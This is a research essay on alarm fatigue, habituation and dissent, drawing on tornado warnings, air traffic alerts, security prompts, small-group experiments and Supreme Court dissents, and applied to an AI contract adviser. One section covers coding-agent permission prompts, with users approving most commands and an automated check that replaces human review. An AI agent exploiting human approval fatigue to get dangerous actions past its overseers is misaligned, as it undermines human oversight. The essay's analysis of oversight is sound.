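The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. By that standard, about three-quarters of its warnings are false.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes in places with higher and lower false-alarm ratios. After controlling for factors such as the tornado's intensity and how early the warning came, it found that a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The data don't include how people responded to the warnings, so the idea that false alarms led people to ignore later warnings is an inference.

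Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) looked for that link in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. They phoned 804 people after 17 tornadoes or tornado scares, within about a month of each, and asked what they had done. In their model, people in counties with a false-alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher had 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

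This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The false-alarm ratio varied only between places, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 places, which could have differed in many other ways. Only 11% of the phone numbers led to an interview.

It is also unclear how the false alarms could have had this effect, because people hardly seemed to notice them. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area from 1 to 10, 64.8% answered 1 or 2. These ratings didn't predict whether people had acted, and the actual false alarm ratio didn't predict the ratings once Trainor and colleagues controlled for other factors. The Weather Service has no system for telling people that a warning was false, so they have to work it out themselves. They may have learned to respond less without being able to report why, but the differences between counties could also have another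 cause.

Lim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in four surveys with 4,162 people. Neither the county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had acted on a past warning. Those who *believed* false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 0.8% higher for each additional percentage point in their estimate of the false-alarm ratio. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%.

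Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Judging from the reported p-values, an effect as large as the one in the phone interviews would fall far outside these surveys' margin of error. However, the surveys relied on people's memories of a tornado that may have been years earlier, and they counted collecting supplies as action. People who take shelter may also remember false alarms better because they sheltered needlessly, which could explain why people who gave higher estimates of false alarms also took more action.

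Other studies are just as divided. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a series of small effects. Where false alarms were more common, people noticed more of them, which was linked to less trust in the Weather Service and, in turn, less inclination to respond to a hypothetical warning. This fits a cry-wolf effect, but the study measured intentions rather than actions. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found no significant effect of past false alarms on intentions to shelter.

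False warnings probably make people somewhat less responsive to later ones, at least in some places, but the evidence doesn't suggest that responses collapse even when three-quarters of warnings are false. This is moderately encouraging for an adviser whose objections are correct 25% of the time.

People also fail to take shelter for reasons unrelated to earlier warnings. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the area that day. The survivors followed the threat closely and kept reassessing it, but many had nowhere safe to go, especially those in manufactured homes. A researcher who recorded only whether they sheltered might have concluded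 that they were complacent. Similarly, a manager who signs a contract despite an AI's correct objection may have no other supplier.

The Weather Service has taken the cry-wolf effect seriously anyway. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, it concluded that many residents had become "desensitized or complacent" about sirens because they seemed to sound so often. (That could be habituation to the siren as much as a loss of belief in it.) The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters then reduced the share of false warnings from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but detected fewer storms. The gain in precision was small, and people in the path of a missed tornado got no warning. An AI adviser with a higher threshold for objecting would likewise miss more real problems.

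### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert tells a controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to study 497 real-world alerts. For each, they recorded whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response and how quickly, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

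Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond late, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often than elsewhere. The researchers concluded that there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that nuisance alerts made up 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports, and 44% of those near airports. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. That is a reasonable way to estimate how many alerts are useful, but it can't reveal a cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that a jaded controller ignored might be counted as a nuisance. Judging the alerts from radar tracks instead avoids this problem.

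Controllers have good reason to tolerate false alerts because they can see both aircraft on the screen, and Wickens and colleagues found that they frequently acted before the alert appeared. If controllers were watching closely enough to catch every conflict themselves, they could have ignored the alerts completely and the radar tracks would look much the same. The study is therefore good evidence that false alerts didn't make flying less safe, but weaker evidence that controllers still paid attention to the alerts.

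False alerts did reduce compliance among student pilots in a simulator. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had them do a task like steering an aircraft while a cockpit display alerted them to nearby traffic. As the alerts became more error-prone, the pilots complied less and did better at the steering task. They could check the alerts against a traffic display, but checking took attention away from steering, and they apparently decided that the alerts weren't worth it. Manzey and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave their students a second task. The students and the controllers also differed in experience and stakes, so workload may not be the whole explanation.

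Even controllers must have a limit to the rate of false alerts they will tolerate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, of which experts judged 313 to be false. A finding about alerts that are right half the time is weak evidence about a system with so many false alerts.

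### Mistakes that people can understand

Controllers may also tolerate false alerts because many have an understandable cause. If two aircraft were converging and one then turned as planned, the controller can see why the system raised an alert. LeClerc cites a study of drivers by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin (2001), which linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise their cause. Hurricane warnings may be similar, since people can see that there was a storm even if it turned away. According to a 1991 review that LeClerc also cites, most people who evacuate unnecessarily would evacuate again.

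The tornado research provides less support. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41.1% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35.2% described one with no good basis, in some cases an outright lie. Their definition didn't predict whether they had taken action. This isn't strong evidence against the idea, though, because how someone defines false alarms in general is a poor guide to how they judged the last one they experienced.

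Suppose an AI adviser objects that a contract has no limit on liability, and the manager finds the limit in an appendix. The manager can see how the mistake arose and might reasonably read the next objection. If the adviser had invented a clause, the manager would have much more reason to doubt the next one, even though both mistakes lower the adviser's precision equally.

### Objections that the principal can check

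A principal who can check objections has a better option than matching. A manager who carefully checks all 140 objections from the 32% adviser could stop 45 flawed contracts. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 23 hours over 1,000 contracts. That is little time if a bad contract costs thousands of dollars, but a lot if it costs fifty.

Checking a warning also takes time, which may not be available. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where a dam's warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if it sounded again, she would probably panic at first but then wait to find out whether the alarm was real. That delay could be fatal if she had to outrun a flood. The same habit would be harmless, and even desirable, in a manager who had a week to decide whether to sign a contract.

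Being able to check has a drawback for the adviser too, because it exposes the adviser's mistakes. People in tornado country guessed that 39% of warnings were false. The real figure was more than twice that, and this underestimate may have protected the warnings' credibility. A manager who checks 140 objections will find that 95 were wrong. Air traffic controllers can see their false alerts just as clearly, and they kept responding to true conflicts when about half of the alerts were false, but they were already watching the aircraft. An adviser is most useful when it points out a flaw the manager hasn't noticed, and the manager will only find that flaw by taking the objection seriously enough to check it.

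The road-salting experiments suggest that people take an objection more seriously when it gives the probability of a problem in the case at hand. Telling people the chance of freezing on that particular night helped, whereas a general explanation of how the aid worked did not. An adviser reviewing a contract could likewise give the probability that it is flawed and point to the suspect clause, so that the manager could decide which objections to check first.

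## Browser security warnings and permission prompts

Experiments with security warnings on computers and phones are probably the clearest evidence that repetition alone can weaken a response. Researchers have compared two groups who see the same number of warnings and the same number of false ones, but one group's warnings always look the same while the other's keep changing in appearance. If the first group heeds fewer warnings, overload and the cry-wolf effect are unlikely explanations, since both should affect the two groups alike. This comparison would be hard to run with tornado warnings or in a busy hospital.

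### How to recognise habituation

Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation in 1966, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009, and Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, give a shortened version of the ten features it now has. Four matter most for warnings:

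- The response declines as the stimulus repeats, usually fast at first and then more slowly until it levels off.
- It recovers, at least partly, if the stimulus stays away for a while.
- It returns when the stimulus changes. A different stimulus can even revive the response to the original one.
- Some of the decline spreads to similar stimuli.

In the 1966 list, habituation can spread to other stimuli, whereas in the 2009 list it is partly specific to one stimulus. Both can be true, because the spread depends largely on how similar the new stimulus is to the old one. In both lists, habituation is faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. A very intense stimulus may cause no noticeable habituation.

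These features help to separate habituation from tiredness. A tired person responds weakly to everything, so a new stimulus shouldn't restore the response. They also help to separate it from learned distrust, which is what drives the cry-wolf effect. A night's rest or a new background colour gives nobody a reason to think that warnings have become more accurate, so if either restores the response, distrust probably wasn't the whole problem. (The test isn't perfect, because people might take a redesigned warning for the product of a different and better system.)

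Habituation is often useful. *Habituation as optimal filtering* gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that folds its leaflets when touched. Folding interferes with photosynthesis, and the plant reopens its leaflets during rain even though the drops keep hitting them. But people can tune out a written warning before reading enough of it to learn whether it matters.

### Warnings that change their appearance

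Researchers long inferred habituation to security warnings without measuring it. In a 2012 study, for example, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) looked for habituation directly with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. In a 2016 study of 25 people, members of the same group compared twelve such changes. A warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom held attention best.

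Those were single laboratory sessions. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people through five consecutive days of brain scans and eye tracking. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each. Twenty stayed the same, and the other 20 appeared with a different one of the four changes each time. Participants also saw pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones a day, which let the researchers separate habituation from general fatigue.

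People's eyes paused on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number of pauses fell by about 0.25 with each repeat of a warning, or about 0.75 by the fourth viewing. By the next day it had risen by 0.37, roughly half of what had been lost. Brain activity in the scans also recovered overnight, except before the last day. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in eye pauses by about a third within a day and about a fifth across the week, but it didn't increase the overnight recovery.

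Fifteen people looked at 160 warnings a day in a scanner, which is very unlike ordinary computer use. Vance and colleagues point out that looking less at a warning can be harmless if people recognise it and have already decided to do the safe thing. So they also ran a field experiment that measured what people did.

In the field experiment, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but claimed no connection with. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install apps that requested any of four risky permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or recording audio at any time, and quizzed them to make sure they knew which four. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while for the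 other 47 its design changed at random each time. The researchers replaced the set of four designs every four days.

Each student saw about 71 warnings, fewer than five a day. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the apps with risky permissions. After three weeks, the rate was 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the changing one. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of rejecting a risky app fell by about 2.7% with each warning when the design stayed the same, and by about 1.2% when it varied. The odds were about twice as high after a break of a day or more, although that estimate is fairly uncertain.

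This is a large decline for such a low rate of warnings, and overload can hardly explain it. The cry-wolf effect might, because nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups. That is a good argument against the cry-wolf effect as the cause of the 21-point gap between them, but the group with changing warnings also fell by 11 points. The cry-wolf effect could have caused that fall, as could boredom with the task or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent. However, at the end of the three weeks, students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones, which counts against learned distrust. They may have stopped believing that these particular apps would do any harm, but they still thought the permissions were dangerous.

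Students rated these permissions as very serious, yet by the end of the three weeks those who saw the unchanging warning accepted 45% of the apps that asked for them. This is also a reason to doubt that serious objections will be exempt from habituation, even though intense stimuli cause less of it.

Changing the appearance seems to be a remedy for at least three weeks, but it may not last for years. Both lists of features include the finding that a novel stimulus revives an old response less each time, and an adviser would eventually run out of new colours and animations. Changing the appearance also doesn't make the objections more accurate. If the purchasing manager's adviser is right 32% of the time, a design that makes the manager read every objection will mostly draw attention to mistaken ones.

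### Spread from routine messages to serious ones

A warning can lose some of its force before anyone has seen it. For *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and animations. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" to dismiss a small notification showing their score. Half saw a security prompt in place of the first notification, and the other half saw it in place of the fifteenth, after dismissing 14 notifications. The prompt was supposedly triggered by the website that the picture came from.

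The researchers used four prompts that resembled the score notification to different degrees. The percentages below are calculated from the odds they reported, and each is based on about 60 people.

| Security prompt | Resemblance to the notification | Clicked through with no earlier notifications | Clicked through after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
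| Install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs) | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

People became much more likely to accept the location prompt and probably the add-on prompt, though the evidence for the add-on prompt is borderline. Acceptance showed no sign of increasing for the two prompts that looked different. Each participant saw only one security prompt, so they couldn't have learned from earlier false ones. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a prompt. They responded to it about as fast after 14 notifications as after none, so they weren't speeding up at everything.

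However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of appearance. The four prompts concerned different risks, and a request to save a program file may have seemed out of place in a picture-sorting task. People also dismissed that prompt somewhat faster after 14 notifications, so the dissimilar prompts may not have been fully protected from habituation. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. That learning would matter most for the prompts that resembled the notification. It would be as much a motor habit as a loss of attention, although the result for the user would be the same.

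A later study with the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), added two field experiments and another brain-imaging experiment. It found that habituation spreads from notifications to warnings, and that making warnings look different or require a different kind of response reduces the spread. It also argues that because the process is unconscious, it can affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification.

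This is a problem for an AI adviser that puts all its comments in one format. Many assistants give praise, minor caveats and grave objections in the same panel and the same even tone. If habituation spreads between them, we should count all the messages, not only the objections. The adviser with 70% precision objects to only 64 of the manager's 1,000 contracts. But if it also writes a few approving lines about each of the other 936, the manager will read about 15 approvals for every objection, almost the same ratio as in the Batman experiment. A higher threshold for objecting would make this worse by putting even more approvals between objections.

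The adviser could reduce habituation by saying nothing about sound contracts, or by keeping a separate format for serious objections. That format could require a different response, such as having the manager type the name of the disputed clause instead of clicking "OK". It would have to stay rare, since people can habituate to it too.

### Coding agents that ask for permission

Many programmers now get permission prompts from coding agents as part of their working day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on the user's computer, and by default it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

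The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show habituation, just as a high override rate doesn't prove alarm fatigue among doctors. If 7 in 100 requests should be refused, a perfectly attentive user would approve 93%, and more if fewer should be refused. Habituation is also a change over time, and a single average doesn't show whether new users approved less often.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic gives a newer figure of 97% and acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% isn't evidence of growing fatigue, since the agent, its users and their requests may all have changed. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of prompts, which shows that they don't approve everything the agent proposes. But a plan covers a whole piece of work, so users have many more reasons to want a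 different one than to forbid a routine command.

Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

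This is much better evidence than the approval rate, and the decline is what we would expect from habituation, but the result doesn't establish the cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who click without reading may also get through more prompts. Testers who had already approved 50 harmless commands had some reason to expect another harmless one, and they may have been tired. None of their own code was at risk. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that human review works poorly.

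Early in a session, about five testers in six already approved the dangerous command, so what happened during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Years of clicking through similar boxes may have habituated them before they arrived, since habituation can spread between similar messages. Or they may never have read permission prompts carefully, in which case they had little attention to lose.

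Many users have simply turned the prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. These users have deliberately decided that the interruptions aren't worth it, and they lose the warnings that matter along with the rest. A manager who finds an adviser tiresome can presumably shut out all of the adviser's objections too.

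In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Safe actions now go ahead without a prompt. When the check blocks something, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user, and the manual prompts come back after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users therefore see far fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should be worth reading. The test with the planted commands didn't address whether users read these prompts more carefully.

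### When differently worded objections are the same stimulus

A permission prompt has a fixed layout with a changing command inside it. An AI's objections vary much more, since a language model can word each one differently. This variety might keep the manager's attention fresh, like the changing designs in the app store.

The app-store experiment gives some reason to doubt that changing a warning's text is enough to prevent habituation if its appearance stays the same. The warning that always looked the same listed different permissions from app to app, yet students' rejection of risky apps still fell from 87% to 55%. The variety was limited, however. There were 13 safe permissions and four risky ones, and each student saw about 26 risky warnings, so the same few dangers kept coming back.

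Other experiments suggest why. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which people dismissed the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its message then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Vance and colleagues use the theory that people automatically compare what they see with a mental model of what they saw before, and give it less attention if the two match. If so, new wording can only draw more attention if people take in enough of it to notice the change.

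Two objections therefore probably count as the same stimulus if they match in the part the manager takes in before deciding whether to read on. If every objection appears in the same grey box and starts by praising the contract before raising "one potential concern", the manager will see nearly the same thing in the first second, however original the third sentence is. An objection that opens with "Clause 14 lets the supplier double the price" differs from the others immediately. This is an inference from experiments on short warnings, and it needs a direct test with written objections.

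People can also treat two warnings as the same after reading them both. In a 2009 study that Vance and colleagues cite, people who had correctly judged the risk of a browser warning on a library website wrongly applied the same judgment when the warning appeared on a bank website. They had understood the message and remembered their earlier answer, much like the junior doctors who dismissed whole types of alert. A new colour or opening line would do little to prevent this mistake. The adviser would have to explain why this case differs from the one the manager has already rejected.

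## Human dissenters, sincere and assigned

A user who sees a security warning only has to decide whether it is right, but someone who hears a colleague's objection can also consider whether the colleague believes it, has stuck to it, and risked anything by raising it. Social psychologists have tested the effects of sincerity and consistency in experiments, and they have an influential theory about what people lose by disagreeing.

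### A minority that never wavers

People sometimes become more persuasive by repeating an objection. The best-known evidence comes from *Influence of a Consistent Minority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969), in which groups of six named the colour of 36 slides, all in different shades of blue. Two members of each group were actors working for the researchers, and the other four were real participants, 172 in all. In some groups the actors called every slide green. In others they called 24 green and 12 blue.

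When the actors never wavered, the real participants said "green" 8.42% of the time, an average of about three of the 36 slides per person. When the actors wavered, participants said it 1.25% of the time, or less than one slide for every two people. The consistent actors seem to have changed more than spoken answers. Moscovici and colleagues also tested colour discrimination, and took the results as evidence that participants now divided blue from green differently. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) later described the effect as influencing both public and private responses. A count of changed answers, such as an override rate, would have missed the change in private responses.

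The actors who dissented 36 times out of 36 had several times the influence of those who dissented 24 times, even though all their objections were false. If repetition always weakened dissent, the actors who dissented more often should have had less influence.

However, the experiment didn't compare frequent dissent with rare dissent. The wavering actors also dissented often, on two slides out of three, but they differed from the consistent actors in calling some blue slides green and others blue for no apparent reason. The figures are averages over the whole session, so they don't show whether the thirtieth "green" had less effect than the third. Even the consistent actors left more than nine answers in ten unchanged.

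The actors also repeated one claim in a single sitting, whereas an AI adviser that objects to 140 contracts makes many different claims over months. The closest equivalent to a wavering actor would be an adviser that objects to a missing liability cap in one contract and accepts the same omission in the next. An adviser that drops an objection as soon as the manager pushes back might have the same problem. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists resistance to pressure among the traits that Moscovici thought gave a minority influence, though he considered consistency the most important.

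A purchasing manager who wants fewer objections could have the adviser suppress a third of them at random, but then it would treat similar contracts differently, much as the wavering actors treated similar slides. Raising its threshold for objecting would also reduce the number, and would hold every contract to the same standard.

Moscovici thought that minorities and majorities persuade people differently. *Minority Influence* (2015) explains that he attributed a majority's influence to informational pressure (people assume that the others are probably right) and normative pressure (they want to fit in). Two people out of six can exert little of either, so they presumably have to make the others look again. An AI adviser is in a similar position when it disagrees with a whole purchasing team. When it disagrees with a single manager, neither side is a majority, so the colour experiment is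 a looser guide.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Organisations that want more dissent sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person privately thinks. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published experiments on whether this assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered a case about how much compensation to award, and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third, person B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that B really held the opposing view, while others believed that the experimenter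 had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same either way. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate mainly came up with thoughts that supported their initial view, while those who faced a sincere dissenter thought more broadly. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must come from what participants believed about the person making them.

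One possible explanation is that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, where participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that he or she disagreed, or didn't know either way. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. Sincere dissent did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate. So a dissenter who believes the argument may still have less effect if someone else assigned it, perhaps because listeners also care whether the person chose to speak up.

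Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement "has a stimulating quality for your own thinking", whereas people can't argue properly with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist).

The finding that people dug in suggests that objections can fail for reasons other than fatigue. A manager who reads a critique, thinks of an answer to each point and signs the contract may feel more confident than before, and this could happen with the first objection. But the compensation experiment measured only what people thought about a single case, and did not establish that anyone made a worse decision.

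In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option before they met, and in others they disagreed. Some groups of each type also had a devil's advocate. Genuine disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to counter the bias towards seeking information that supported the option a group already favoured. This test is more realistic than Nemeth's but provides weaker evidence about sincerity itself, because people who really disagree may also have better or more varied arguments.

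Sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start succeeded more often, even when none of them had initially preferred the best candidate. The disagreement led them to discuss the case more thoroughly.

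This complicates the precision calculation, which treats a mistaken objection as pure waste. A manager who rereads a contract because of a mistaken objection to clause 14 may notice a real problem in clause 9. But this benefit depends on the manager rereading the contract, and few people will keep rereading if 95 out of 140 objections are wrong.

### Evidence that assigned dissent helps

Other experiments favour devil's advocates. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published one in 1986, in which groups devised a company strategy by one of three methods. Some groups used a devil's advocate procedure. Others used dialectical inquiry, where part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The rest discussed the case until they reached a consensus. Groups using either method with built-in conflict produced better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than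 the consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to explain the advantage, comparing each group's recommendations with those its members made individually. Groups with a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, and consensus groups did not. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a wider review, Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research, which also found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't.

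These results mostly don't contradict Nemeth's, because the comparisons are different. Schweiger and his colleagues compared assigned dissent with little or no organised dissent, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared it with sincere dissent. A devil's advocate could easily be better than nobody and worse than a real opponent. It is harder to reconcile these results with the finding that the devil's advocate made people hold more firmly to their original view, since a group that only rehearses that view shouldn't reach better decisions.

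The procedure may explain the difference. In Schweiger's devil's advocate groups, one half presented a plan, the other half criticised it, and the first half revised it until both could accept the result. The people in Nemeth's compensation experiment could read the opposing arguments and move on. If this is the reason, a purchasing manager will benefit more from an adviser whose objections need a written answer than from one whose objections need only a click. The manager may like answering in writing less, as the lower satisfaction in the 1986 experiment suggests, and may stop doing it.

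An AI adviser isn't clearly a sincere dissenter or an assigned one. Its developers or users have given it the task of finding flaws, but unlike a devil's advocate, it may object only when its analysis finds one. Researchers have also explicitly assigned AI the role of devil's advocate. In Nemeth's experiments, the effect of dissent depended on what the listener believed about the dissenter, so two managers could respond differently to the same adviser if one thought it was reporting a finding and the other thought it was objecting as a matter of routine.

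### What dissent costs the dissenter

A colleague who objects too often may lose the group's goodwill. The psychologist Hollander (1958) proposed an account of how this works in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*. He wanted to explain why leaders seem to conform closely to their group's norms yet have unusual freedom to change them. He proposed that leaders conform to norms and change them at different times.

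In Hollander's theory, each member of a group has a balance of "idiosyncrasy credit", made up of the favourable impressions other members have formed of them. The larger the balance, the further the member can depart from the group's expectations before the group applies sanctions. Members earn credit by conforming early on and by being good at the group's task. Being likeable or having status elsewhere also helps. Members lose credit when they deviate, and they lose more if the deviation is serious or frequent. A high-status member loses less than a marginal one for the same offence. When someone's balance reaches zero, the others no longer regard them as a member.

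If a new buyer on a purchasing team challenges the preferred supplier in the first week, the team may decide that the buyer is difficult. If the buyer first spends a year negotiating good contracts in the usual way, the team is more likely to tolerate the same challenge. The theory also gives a reason, other than habituation, the cry-wolf effect or overload, for frequent objections to lose force. The group might come to resent the person making them, even if each objection is fresh, correct and easy to read.

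Hollander's paper is theoretical, with no experiment of its own. He concedes that treating a group's opinion of someone as a single balance is only an approximation, and he warns that having a lot of credit doesn't necessarily bring influence. That warning helps reconcile his theory with the colour experiment. The actors had earned no credit and must have looked incompetent from the first slide, yet the ones who deviated most changed the most answers. Credit may determine whether a group tolerates a dissenter, while consistency affects whether the dissenter persuades anyone.

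Much of the theory depends on what the group expects from a particular person. Hollander points out that a leader whom the group expects to innovate can lose status by playing safe. Similarly, a manager who installs an adviser to find flaws expects it to object, so objecting breaks no norm, and silence about an obvious flaw would be worse. But in Hollander's theory, credit also comes from competence at the task. If the adviser keeps making mistaken objections, the manager will think less of its ability, which is probably the main source of credit for a piece of software.

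A devil's advocate also has permission to disagree, and so loses little or no credit by doing it. This could be why assigned dissent is less stimulating. A costly signal is informative because the sender gives up or risks something to send it. When a colleague risks the group's goodwill to oppose a plan, the others learn that the colleague thinks the problem is serious. They learn much less from someone who was going to object anyway. Nemeth's experiments fit this explanation, but they varied whether dissent was sincere or assigned without separately varying what the dissenter stood to lose. Listeners might instead find a real opponent more interesting to argue with.

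### Dissents read aloud at the US Supreme Court

Supreme Court justices usually dissent only in writing, but occasionally they mark a dissent as more serious than others by also reading from it aloud in the courtroom when the Court announces its decision. Blake and Hacker, in *The Brooding Spirit of the Law*, counted 3,683 dissenting opinions in the Court's terms from 1969 to 2007. Justices read 116 of them aloud, or about 3%, and never more than ten in a year.

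Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that reading a dissent aloud from the bench showed that the dissenters considered the Court's opinion "not just wrong, but grievously misguided", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Pandemic means a silent June at the Supreme Court*. SCOTUSblog adds that justices may do it when they worry that people won't appreciate how important their views are. Blake and Hacker call it the "nuclear option" and suspect that it happens when bargaining between justices has broken down beyond repair.

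Their statistical model supports some of this. Justices were more likely to read a dissent aloud when the majority was small and when the case concerned privacy. It also mattered whether the Court had ruled on the constitutionality of a law or formally changed a precedent.

Justices read 3.77% of dissents aloud when the dissenter and the author of the majority opinion were closest in ideology, and 2.77% when they were furthest apart. Blake and Hacker had predicted the reverse. They therefore suspect a breakdown in bargaining, since justices with similar views would normally expect to reach an agreement. But an earlier study by Johnson, Black and Ringsmuth, which used a smaller set of readings and included concurring opinions, found the opposite pattern. The meaning of a reading is therefore less certain than the justices' own explanations suggest.

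It is even harder to tell whether readings have any effect. They can't change the ruling, because the Court has already decided the case. The intended audience is the press, the public, Congress or some future court. The usual success story is the 2007 case of Lilly Ledbetter, who had sued her employer over unequal pay. Ginsburg read her dissent aloud and called on Congress to overturn the majority's interpretation of the law, which Congress did in 2009. But her written opinion made the same appeal, and the 2008 elections had since enlarged the Democratic majorities in Congress and brought in a sympathetic president.

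Press coverage doesn't settle the question either. Blake and Hacker decided against using front-page stories to measure a case's importance, because a reading makes a case more newsworthy. Measuring the effect of readings has the reverse problem, since important cases attract both readings and coverage. *Oral Dissenting on the Supreme Court* adds that the practice has a long history, that justices have different reasons for it, and that its influence varies with the situation.

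The justices also differ in how often they read dissents aloud. John Paul Stevens read the most, 20, but they were only 3.4% of those he wrote. Ginsburg read 10.6% of hers, the highest share of any justice in the period, and her Ledbetter dissent still became one of the best known. One famous case can't show that her readings kept their effect, but it suggests that a justice doesn't have to read as small a share as Stevens did.

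The Court's practice resembles the tiered drug alerts that worked well in one hospital system, since both use a separate format to mark the most serious messages. Unlike issuing a drug alert, though, reading a dissent aloud may harm a justice's relations with colleagues. Chief justices did it only twice in the whole period, and Blake and Hacker suggest that they are more concerned with keeping good relations on the Court. An AI adviser could have a special format for grave objections, but the adviser would lose nothing by using it. The manager would have to learn from experience that the adviser reserves it for serious problems.

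### Israel's devil's advocate office

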